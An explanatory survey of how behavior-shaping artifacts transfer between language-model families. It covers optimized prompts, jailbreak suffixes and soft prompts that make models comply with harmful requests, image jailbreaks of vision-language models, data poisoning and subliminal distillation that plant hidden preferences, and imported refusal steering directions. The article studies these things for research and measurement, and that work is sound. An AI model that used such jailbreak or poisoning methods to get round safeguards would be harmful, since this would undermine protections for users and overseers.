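# How far behavior-shaping artifacts transfer between different model families

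## What is transferred and how transfer is measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People change how it behaves by giving it instructions or training it on more examples, and those who mean harm search for inputs that get around its rules. An artifact is anything made to change a model's behavior, such as a prompt, a string of characters or a set of training data. Its maker usually works with one model, called the source model. Transfer is the part of the artifact's effect that also appears in another model, called the target model.

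An optimized prompt is a set of instructions that someone has refined by trial and scoring. A travel company might use software to try hundreds of wordings for its booking assistant, keep the best one, and a year later move to a cheaper model from a different developer. An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish, that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A fraudster might find one using a free model on a home computer, then append it to a request for a phishing email in a commercial chatbot. Poisoned training data is data that an attacker has designed to give a model a particular behavior. Someone might train a chatbot on a free set of questions and answers to make it terser, and find that it also keeps praising one politician.

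Traits can also spread without an attack, through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). For example, a startup might train a small model on ten thousand sample answers from a large model to give it a skill, and the small model may also pick up some of the large model's quirks. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a trait is transferred through data that has no visible connection to it. In the standard example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes only lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists then names the owl as its favorite animal. These artifacts differ widely in how much of their effect survives a change of model.

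### Tokens, weights and training

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more. At each position the model computes one score, a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into next-token probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)), where z(i) is the logit of token i.

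If the vocabulary held only dog, cat and owl, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An artifact that raised owl's logit from 0 to 2 would give owl and dog a probability of about 42% each.

A model computes its logits through a long chain of arithmetic. The numbers in that chain that stay the same from input to input are the model's weights, and there are often billions of them. The intermediate results for a particular input are its activations. Training data changes the weights, while a prompt or suffix affects the logits through the activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

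A model's weights begin as random numbers. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text well but is a poor assistant. Later training turns it into a product. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way, using sample answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and shifts the weights towards the better one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights according to the score of each attempt. Whoever runs the finished product can then write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. Experimenters also use system prompts, because one line of text is the easiest way to give a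 teacher model a trait.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weights fixed and learn a small correction to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is W + BA, where B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. With r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In hard-label distillation, the student model trains on text generated by the teacher. In soft-label distillation, it trains on the teacher's full next-token probabilities at each position, which provide far more information but require access to those probabilities.

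### What "another model" can mean

Two models may have the same or different initial random weights, pretraining text, order of that text, architecture (the number, size and layout of their layers), tokenizer, later training and vendor. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varies several of these properties separately, using families of small research models. Some of the models differ only in the order of their training text, and others in the text itself, in size or in architecture. Some properties constrain others; for example, models with different numbers of layers cannot have started from the same weights. Soft-label distillation compares probabilities token by token, so for pairs from different families the researchers could use only the tokens on which both vocabularies agreed.

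Even in this simple setting, Tang and colleagues found that a set of published models supposed to have different initial weights had all started from the same ones. They had to retrain two models themselves to get the comparison they wanted.

A commercial product's name is an even worse guide to its model family. The American company Cursor sells a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which Cursor trained further on code and then with reinforcement learning. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the company confirmed the connection after users found references to Kimi and asked about them, and an executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing. A suffix that worked on both Composer 2 and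 Kimi K2.5 would have transferred between two providers' models, but one of those models is built on the other.

Models that share a name and later training can also have different base models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six smaller models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made by training existing models on the same 800,000 examples. Four of them, including the 7-billion-parameter version, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and two, including the 8-billion-parameter version, started from Meta's Llama 3 series.

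Outsiders can sometimes work out which model was fine-tuned from which. Repeated fine-tuning produces a family tree with a pretrained model at the root. The direction of descent matters for risk because a child model starts from its parent's weights and inherits its weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that publishers on sharing sites such as Hugging Face may not state a model's base, and that nobody verifies what they do state. Its method uses the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, an increase that descendants inherit. Given those examples, the method picked the right parent for 74% of models, compared with 13 to 17% for guessing. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a simpler test that needs only outputs. It checks whether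 two models agree with each other more closely than expected from either chance or a set of unrelated control models.

### Gains, controls and the retained share

Take an invented case. An artifact is meant to make models name the owl as their favorite animal. The source model does so in 5% of its answers without the artifact and in 65% with it. The target goes from 5% to 17%. The source has gained 60 points and the target 12, so the retained share is 12/60, or 20%. In general:

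retained share = (target with artifact − target control) / (source with artifact − source control)

When the artifact is training data, the source figure should come from a fresh copy of the source model trained on that data, because the teacher did not learn from it.

A reader needs both the absolute gain and the retained share, because the share doesn't show how large the effect is. If an artifact moves both models from 5% to 8%, the retained share is 100%, but the gain is only three points. The share is also unreliable when the source's gain is small, because that gain is the denominator, and a point or two of noise in it can change the result substantially. When the source is already near 100%, it has no room left to rise, so the share makes transfer to the target look better than it is.

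*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports transfer both within and across model families. A Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote one million number sequences, and a Qwen student and a Llama student each trained on them. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from 0 of 1,000 before training, so the gain was small but visible and the retained share was probably less than a tenth. Each setting had a single training run, but runs on a fifth of the data, with two per student, showed the same gap.

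The measured effect depends on which baseline is subtracted. For a prompt or a suffix, the same target without the artifact is usually an adequate baseline. Training data needs a stricter one, because fine-tuning on almost anything shifts a model's answers to open-ended questions. The fair comparison is a control student, which has the same starting model, training recipe, and kind and amount of data, but whose data comes from a teacher without the trait. Suppose that in the invented case the target's control student names the owl 14% of the time. Then 9 of the target's 12 points came from training on that sort of data, and only 3 from the trait. If the source's control stays at 5%, the retained share drops from 20% to 5%.

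In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) score every student as the difference between its trait score and that of a matched control. Number data from an unmodified Qwen teacher was enough to substantially shift the animal and plant preferences of students from other model families. Had they used raw scores, they would have attributed this entire shift to the trait.

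A baseline measured before training still helps catch the crudest errors. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student from the OLMo family, trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a dog preference, named the dog in 13.2% of answers, up from 11.9% before training. The 95% interval around the result, 12.3% to 14.2%, is just above the baseline, but it accounts only for sampling error across 5,000 answers. In the matching experiment with tigers, the student's score fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. Since drift alone can plausibly move a score by five points, a gain of 1.3 points is not evidence of transfer, and the paper counts it as no transfer.

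When transfer fails, a separate test should check whether the target model can learn the behavior at all. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tried to transfer letter-counting skill from a Qwen teacher to Nemotron, a model from another family, through answers to unrelated instructions. The skill did not transfer. Direct training on letter counting then brought Nemotron to 80.9% accuracy, which rules out the possibility that it could not learn the task.

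*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) is a good example of how to report a gain. One student scored 51.22% on a programming test and its matched control scored 45.88%, a difference of 5.34 points with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 9.60. Treating the 51.22% alone as the effect would overstate it about tenfold. The paper also compares such differences with the teacher's own gain over its base model.

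### Success rates that do not compare

Researchers usually score suffixes and other attacks by attack success rate, the share of test questions on which the attacker's intended behavior appears. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published success rates often measure different things. One earlier study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it chose the most promising of 392 responses to each question for its own method and took only one response for the rival. A request that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain harmful questions to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a high-randomness setting and no attack, and got at least one success on 83% of them. A transfer experiment that allows retries on the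 source model but only one attempt on the target will therefore show a loss caused by the unequal number of attempts rather than by the models.

The judge is another source of trouble. Usually a program or a second model decides whether each response counts as a success. If the true success rate is α, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of real successes and wrongly passes a fraction FPR of failures, the expected measured rate is

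TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge undercounts for one system and overcounts for the other, so they score 46% and 60%. Comparisons across model families are especially prone to this problem because families word refusals differently. For instance, two judges often mistook one style of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

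### One pair, one run

When a study tests only one source model and one target model, its conclusion can depend heavily on which pair it uses. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 write short answers to everyday questions under hidden instructions to favor Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. They filtered out visible references and trained student models from three families on the remaining answers. The table gives the share of "name your favorite" questions on which each student produced the planted answer. Students trained on clean data scored 0% throughout.

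| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (12B) | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 96% | 12% |

Measured transfer depends on the trait and the target model. A researcher who tested only Reagan on Gemma 4 would report a weak attack that barely works within its own family. Testing only Reagan on Qwen3 would suggest near-total transfer to a different family, yet Qwen3 shows the least transfer for Catholicism. Results also depend on which model is the source and which is the target. In soft-label experiments by Tang and colleagues, a 160-million-parameter research model passed a preference to every larger model in its line, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them.

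Changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, can also change the outcome. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) compares eight teachers that differed only in their seed. All eight expressed the intended trait every time, but the share of their data that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, so students of apparently identical teachers would have had very different amounts of data to learn from. Dong and colleagues average their main results over three seeds, which is a reasonable minimum.

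Experimenters can also mislead themselves by testing many traits and reporting only those that changed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, suggests fixing the list of traits in advance, training one student for each, and scoring every student on every trait. Transfer is the rise in each student's score on the trait it was taught, after subtracting any general rise in that student's scores across traits and in that trait's scores across students. For three traits (business, politics and entertainment), the remaining rise was 0.15 on the scoring scale, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.24. A second experiment, on the entertainment trait alone, paired teachers and students across five seeds of one small model. Only two of the five seeds showed much ability to teach or learn the trait.

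## Changes to inputs and changes to internal activations

A suffix is text, so anyone can paste it into another chatbot. Other artifacts, such as steering vectors and soft prompts, are lists of numbers made for use inside one model, and the same numbers may do something else entirely in another. A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to shift its behavior, for instance toward refusing more requests. A soft prompt is a short sequence of optimized vectors that stands in for words. Models normally begin by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token, but a soft prompt supplies vectors directly, and these need not match any token.

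Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that whether an attack transfers depends on whether it changes a model's input or its internal activations. Attacks on the input can transfer because models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same inputs. Attacks on internal activations transfer only if the two models' activations are geometrically aligned, so that the same direction has the same effect in both.

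### The rotation argument

Take a source network that computes a single score, f(x) = w · φ(x). Here φ(x) is the list of H activations that the network computes from the input x, and w is a list of H weights. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Now build a target network with different activations but the same scores. Pick any invertible matrix Q and set

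φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

The two changes cancel, since w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = f(x) for every x.

An attacker who changes the input from x to x + d gets f(x + d) from both networks, so the harm is the same. If the attacker instead adds δ to the activations, the source's score changes by w · δ, but the target's changes by w̃ · δ = w · Qδ.

For a single δ, these are equal whenever w · Qδ = w · δ, which can happen by chance. For them to be equal for every δ, Qᵀw must equal w. Gupta and colleagues write the two conditions as equivalent, which is correct only if the equality must hold for every δ. For example, let H = 2, let w = (1, 0), and let Q be a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a). Adding δ = (1, 0) raises the source's score by 1 and leaves the target's unchanged. Adding δ = (1, −1) raises both by 1, even though Qᵀw is (0, −1), which is at right angles to w.

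To estimate how much harm usually transfers, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, with reflections allowed, and give the attacker the strongest δ of a given length, which points along w. The transfer ratio is the target's change in score divided by the source's, and it equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Half the time it is negative, meaning the attack pushes the target the wrong way. Its average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)). Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have H = 4,096, which gives about 0.012, or 1.2% of the effect on the source.

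This average falls in proportion to 1/√H, although the paper describes the fall as exponential. A model four times as wide would therefore have an average ratio half as large. The chance of a large ratio does fall exponentially with H. The probability that the ratio's size reaches t is at most 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), so at H = 4,096 the chance of keeping even 10% of the effect is below three in a billion.

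Real models do not differ by a random rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) still gives a reason to take rotations seriously. Language models usually rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. A change of coordinates that stretched some directions more than others would disturb that rescaling, and the later weights could not undo the damage. Therefore, only rotations, possibly combined with an overall change of scale, leave such a model's behavior intact. This result applies to a single model and does not imply that two separately trained models differ by a rotation.

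The more important assumption is that the rotation is random and the attacker does not know it. An attacker who could work out Q would add Q⁻¹δ to the target instead of δ, and the harm would be w̃ · Q⁻¹δ = w · δ, the same as in the source.

### Classifiers and soft prompts

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained ten copies of ResNet18, a small standard network, to sort the photographs in the CIFAR10 collection into ten classes. The copies differed only in their random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. They then looked for a single change that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. When they changed the pixels, the attack worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that had not been used to make it. When they changed the activations at a layer inside the network, success on other networks dropped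 sharply. Changes at the earliest layer they tried sometimes transferred slightly, perhaps because the networks have not diverged much by that point. Optimizing against as many as seven networks at once did not improve transfer, and larger changes strengthened the attack only on the network used to make it.

For language models, the internal attack was a soft prompt of 80 vectors, optimized to make a model comply with harmful requests. A soft prompt only fits models with the same embedding width, so the researchers sorted eight models into three groups by width. The group of width 4,096, for example, contained a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. They attacked each model five times and had another model grade the answers for harmful helpfulness. The soft prompts had almost no effect on the other models in the group. But their success on the model they were optimized for varied a lot between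 attempts, and a weak attack has little effect to transfer, so this is weaker evidence than the result for classifiers.

The same method did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models. They tested each soft prompt on some of the other models, and many worked as well there as on the model they came from.

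Two similarity scores help to explain the contrast. Average cosine similarity compares the two models' activations for the same prompt, number by number, so it drops if one model's axes are rotated. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among prompts within each model, and a rotation leaves it unchanged. Pairs of fine-tuned copies scored above 0.9 on cosine similarity and above 0.99 on CKA. Pairs of independently developed models scored below 0.05 on cosine similarity, but anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99 on CKA. Some unrelated models thus seem to arrange prompts in much the same pattern along different axes, which is the situation in the rotation argument. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out CKA's usual centering step, so a large component common to all prompts could be inflating those scores.)

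A later result between two releases from one developer falls in the middle. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) optimized soft prompts of one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in specialized images, such as aerial photographs. The soft prompts raised its average detection score from 10.8 to 14.7 on a 100-point scale. Loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, they raised that model's score from 9.9 to 10.7, about a fifth of the original gain. The paper gives 17% because it measures both gains from the newer model's baseline. The newer model's average gain was small because the soft prompts helped on 13 of the 20 image collections, by 2.9 points on average, but hurt on the other 7, by 3.1.

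The researchers also had the older model describe the objects with its soft prompt active, condensed those descriptions into written instructions, and gave the instructions to the newer model. The raw vectors did better than the instructions on 18 of the 20 collections. Written instructions can be given to any model, but these lost much of what the soft prompt had encoded.

### Images shown to vision-language models

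A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small connector network converts them into the form the language model uses for input tokens, and the language model writes the answer. Pixels can be adjusted smoothly, so an attacker can optimize an image far more easily than a string of text. If images optimized this way transferred between models, someone could make one on an open model and upload it to a commercial chatbot.

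In 2024, image jailbreaks mostly did not transfer between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models. An optimized image always jailbroke the model it was made with, usually in fewer than 500 steps, but did not jailbreak any other model, even one that shared the source model's vision encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

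The exceptions were near-copies of the source model. Schaeffer and colleagues built four models from the same starting weights and gave three of them extra training data. An image made with the fourth raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the fourth itself. If the fourth also started near 15%, the others showed between a third and three fifths of its increase. Further training weakened the effect. An image made with a model after one pass through the training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, when an ordinary image scored about 30%. Images had no effect on a copy that differed only in having its connector trained separately first, even when they were made with eight of its relatives. On the other targets, images made with eight close relatives raised the score almost to the maximum.

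Gupta and colleagues set out to explain this failure by distinguishing changes to inputs from changes to internal activations. Pixels are inputs, so by the derivation above, a change to them should do the same harm to any two models that compute the same function of an image. The researchers nevertheless class image attacks with internal attacks, because the language model receives an image only as vectors from the connector, and each model's connector produces its own vectors. In support of this, they found that no two of the models they compared had similar image vectors at the connector's output. They also found that attacks did transfer when they optimized those vectors directly against the language model, bypassing the encoder and connector. An attack therefore transfers to the extent that two models respond alike to what the attacker changes, and these models responded alike to text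 but not to fine adjustments of pixels.

Text attacks on the same type of model support this. Gupta and colleagues took 16 vision-language models, optimized a text suffix on two of them at a time, and tried it on the other 14 without showing any of them an image. Transfer was possible but unreliable, with success rates for a single suffix ranging from 0 to 100% across targets. Success tended to be higher when the target's language model came from the same family as the source's, while the choice of vision encoder hardly mattered.

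More recent work has found images that do transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) optimized a single image on a smaller stand-in model and reached an average attack success rate of 32% on commercial models. The method penalizes abrupt variation between neighboring pixels, and the training objective rewards answers for their meaning. Gupta and colleagues also list earlier images that transferred, but note that these either had easier aims, such as only provoking toxic language or producing one specific answer, or used other means, such as meaningful content like written words. The 2024 failure therefore applies to one way of making images and does not show that models are protected in general.

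### Moving vectors through a learned map

An experimenter with access to both models can try to estimate the change of coordinates. In the rotation argument, φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), so the experimenter can run both models on the same texts, collect many pairs of φ(x) and φ̃(x), and fit the linear map that best predicts φ̃(x) from φ(x). That map is an estimate of Q⁻¹.

Soft prompts were the first of these artifacts to be transferred between models. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) trained a small network to convert one model's soft prompts into another's. The training needed either pairs of soft prompts that both models had learned for the same task or examples of the task itself. Less demanding methods use only the models' embeddings. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) includes a baseline converter trained on the embeddings of words that appear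 in both vocabularies. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022) uses embeddings to keep soft prompts working after a developer updates a model.

Early successes in transferring steering vectors were mostly between models of different sizes in the same line. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a model's answer and moved them from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also used small models to steer larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map between models using the vectors they use to score output tokens, and found that steering carried over if those output vectors had similar orientations in the two models.

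The largest test across families is that of Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, who used 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each source model they computed a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. They passed it through a linear map, added the result to the target, and compared the increase in refusals with the increase from the target's own refusal direction. A recovery of 100% means that the imported direction works as well as a native one. (The retained share used elsewhere divides by the source's gain instead.) Recovery depended almost entirely on the texts used to fit the map:

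| Texts used to fit the map | Recovery of refusal steering |
|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| The same, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |
| The same questions, plus similar requests from other collections | 88% |
| Math problems only | 2% |

Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the effect depends on the direction. With the 32 extra requests, recovery averaged 102% both within and between families, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model could steer a 70-billion-parameter one.

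This happens because Armstrong and colleagues fit the map by ridge regression, which looks for the best linear prediction while a penalty λ keeps the coefficients small. If the training activations vary along some direction by a total squared amount s, the map keeps s/(s + λ) of that direction's proper strength, which is 90% at s = 9λ and zero at s = 0. Math problems hardly vary in how harmful they are, so a map fitted to them removes the refusal direction. Armstrong and colleagues based a coverage score on this, which needs only the source's activations. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

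The texts also have to match the format in which the direction is used, not just the topic. For a direction that picks out correct answers, 600 exam questions from the relevant test helped little, because the direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer. Adding such pairs raised recovery on that test from 16% to 88%.

In two other studies, maps between families also worked, at least in part. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model using only neutral text. Imported directions for truthfulness and sentiment had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions. The maps predicted activations less well on texts about those concepts than on neutral text, as would be expected if the neutral text covered the concepts poorly. Murphy and Brostow computed, for each of a set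 of words, the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word. For each of 56 pairings of models from different families, they fitted a single rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The side effects of an imported direction on other words correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the target's own direction. This was 92% of what an unrestricted linear map achieved, so a rotation captures most of what a linear map can transfer between these models, and a shared vocabulary is enough to find it. In one demonstration, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model and added it to the image vectors of a Qwen vision-language model, which then identified an elephant in a photograph of a dog.

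Other results are less favorable. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mapped a direction for broadly harmful behavior between four families. The imported directions changed the targets' behavior, but random directions of the same size changed it about as much. The likelier explanation is that almost any push of that size disrupted the behavior being measured, since poor coverage might explain weak imported directions but not the strong effect of random ones. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal of all 20 ordered pairs of five models, in which imported directions succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the targets' own directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of the imported directions was not statistically significant.

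The choice of layer is another source of disagreement. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that the transfer of refusal steering depends heavily on which layers the map connects, and that it was much stronger from one Llama model to another than from Llama to Qwen. Armstrong and colleagues usually matched layers at the same relative depth and found no such gap between families. The two studies used different maps and measured different changes in refusal, and nobody has run both methods on the same model pairs.

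All the maps for steering vectors require access to both models' internals, which companies do not give to customers who use a model through a web service. Someone with that access gains little from importing a refusal direction. Armstrong and colleagues also built a refusal direction directly in each target model from the same 32 requests, and it recovered 97%, compared with 103% for the imported direction.

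## Prompts optimized to improve performance

A written prompt can be given to another model without aligning the two models' internal representations, so how well it transfers depends on how much of its benefit was specific to the model it was made with. Automatic prompt optimization uses software to search for instructions that raise a model's score on a task.

### How the search works

The developer supplies a starting prompt and some questions with known answers, usually between a few dozen and a few hundred. Two models usually take part. The source model answers the questions, and an optimizer model, often a stronger one, writes new prompts. The method of Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, called GRACE, is a simple example:

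1. Run the source model with the current prompt on the training questions and mark its answers.
2. Show the optimizer model three wrong answers and three right ones, and ask for a revision that fixes the errors and keeps what works.
3. Score the revision on a separate set of validation questions.
4. Keep the revision if it scores higher, and otherwise return to the old prompt.

A candidate revision replaces the current prompt only if it gives the source model a higher validation score. After five rejections in a row, the optimizer model shortens the prompt and replaces narrow rules with general ones, which gives the search a new starting point. The search runs for at most 80 rounds.

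Most of the other studies below use an optimizer called GEPA. It also revises prompts by examining mistakes, but it keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on at least some validation questions, and chooses the next one to revise from that pool. Some other optimizers leave the instructions unchanged and add worked examples from questions the source model got right.

In both GRACE and GEPA, the source model influences the prompt because the optimizer model tries to fix the source model's mistakes, and both methods use the source model's scores to choose which revisions to keep.

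### Task knowledge and corrections for one model

An optimized prompt can contain knowledge about the task, such as advice to look at checks and captures first in a chess puzzle, which may help any model that can follow it. It can also contain corrections for one model's habits, such as a reminder to give the move in the required format, which helps only models that get the format wrong. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) reports that 9.0% of Muse Spark 1.2's answers were illegal or unreadable, compared with 0.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's, even though every model received a list of the legal moves. A sentence in the prompt that fixed this could help Muse Spark 1.2 noticeably but GPT-5.6 Luna hardly at all.

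Shi and colleagues' results suggest that both kinds of content matter. They optimized prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks, then tested them unchanged on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They also optimized prompts directly on GPT-4.1. The table shows each model's gain, in percentage points, over its score with the original instructions.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 (source) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with its own optimized prompt |
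|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a similar movie | +18.6 | +23.6 | +17.1 | +22.1 |
| Naming a shape from drawing commands | +31.5 | +3.0 | +9.0 | +51.5 |
| Classifying translation errors | +18.6 | +2.9 | +7.9 | +12.1 |
| Spotting sarcasm | +9.5 | 0 | 0 | +2.1 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | +5.3 | +6.8 | −4.5 | +9.5 |
| Average | +16.7 | +7.2 | +5.9 | +19.5 |

The average retained share is 43% for Llama and 35% for GPT-4.1, but the averages hide very different cases. The movie prompt worked about as well on the other models as on DeepSeek. The shape prompt lost most of its effect, although GPT-4.1 was capable of the task: it scored 94.5% with its own prompt and 52% with DeepSeek's. Whatever was holding GPT-4.1 back, DeepSeek's prompt mostly didn't address it. (The paper gives two different starting scores for DeepSeek on shapes, 62.5% and 65.5%. The table uses the second, which is the one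 that fits the paper's average.)

The true retained shares may be somewhat higher, because Shi and colleagues tested several of the best prompts from each search and reported the highest test score, which inflates the source model's score. Some test sets are also small. The sarcasm test has 95 questions, so one answer changes the score by about one percentage point.

Prompts from another optimizer, PromptAgent, transferred less well than GRACE's. They raised scores by 12.0 points on DeepSeek but only about a fifth as much on Llama (2.1 points) and GPT-4.1 (2.4 points). GRACE replaces narrow rules with general ones, which might explain the difference, but the transfer experiment did not test GRACE without that step.

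### Chess puzzles

Lesort and colleagues ran six optimizers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for training and another 559 for testing. A puzzle has one to five moves and counts as solved only if the model gets all of them right. Every search started from the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

The researchers then tried each model's best prompt on the seven other models. They excluded GPT-5.6 Luna's because it was the starting sentence, which left 49 pairs of prompt and model. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

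The most useful prompt came from one of the weakest models. Jev 1.13 solved only 7.27% of the puzzles with the starting sentence, but its optimized prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%, or about 17 more puzzles. Optimizing on DeepSeek directly reached 16.28% at best, on average. DeepSeek's 3.1-point gain was also larger than Jev's own, which averaged about two points with the best optimizer. Jev's prompt helped all seven other models, though the smallest gain was a single puzzle.

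The best optimizer for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite raised the model's accuracy by 7.57 points, the largest gain in the study, but the prompt selected from it made five of the seven other models perform worse.

This may be because Jev, unlike the other models, chooses from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it cannot make formatting errors. Correcting the output format therefore could not improve Jev's performance, and any gains more likely came from better chess advice. Worked examples made up about 78% of the length of the prompts that did best on Flash Lite. Examples show a model both what a good move looks like and how to write it down, and the study does not separate the two effects.

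Improvement in 31 of 49 pairs is weaker evidence for general transfer than it looks. Without Jev's prompt, 24 of the remaining 42 pairs improved. The researchers also chose the source prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles they used to measure transfer. Four of the models improved significantly with at least one prompt from another model, but the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. At the 5% level, 49 tests would produce two or three significant results by chance. One of the four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave identical answers on every run, so the study counted any improvement as significant.

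### Language inference

Results were less favorable in a larger comparison. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA separately on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They then tested each model's prompt on every other model, using 400 questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points across the 110 pairs.

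On average, a model gave the same answer with a borrowed prompt as with its own original prompt on 90.4% of the questions, so only about 38 of its 400 answers changed. If those changes were equally likely to gain or lose a right answer, accuracy would typically shift by up to about 1.5 points, so a loss of 1.4 points in one pair could be due to chance. The average over 110 pairs is less affected by chance, but all the pairs share the same 400 questions.

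In another experiment, Chlenski and colleagues gave all 11 models the same ten alternative prompts and measured how far each prompt shifted a model toward one answer or another on each question. One model's shifts explained only about 9% of the variation in another's. The same change of wording thus affected different models on different questions, as one would expect if much of a prompt's effect depends on the model.

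The new prompts made the models' answers more alike overall. One model's answer scores explained 48.0% of the variation in another's, up from 38.5%. The figure was almost the same, 47.9%, when each model used its own optimized prompt. The increase therefore didn't require shared wording, and a clearer statement of the task may have been enough.

Chlenski and colleagues also test whether a borrowed prompt makes the target model behave more like the source model. Let S be the source's original score for an answer, T the target's original score, and T′ the target's score with the borrowed prompt. They correlate S − T with T′ − T across questions. The average correlation was 0.71 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and about zero for GPT-4o. The 0.71 is not good evidence that prompts transfer one model's behavior to another, because both quantities subtract T, which can produce a positive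 correlation by itself. For example, a prompt that simply made the target less confident would lower its high scores and raise its low ones, so the target could appear to move toward almost any source.

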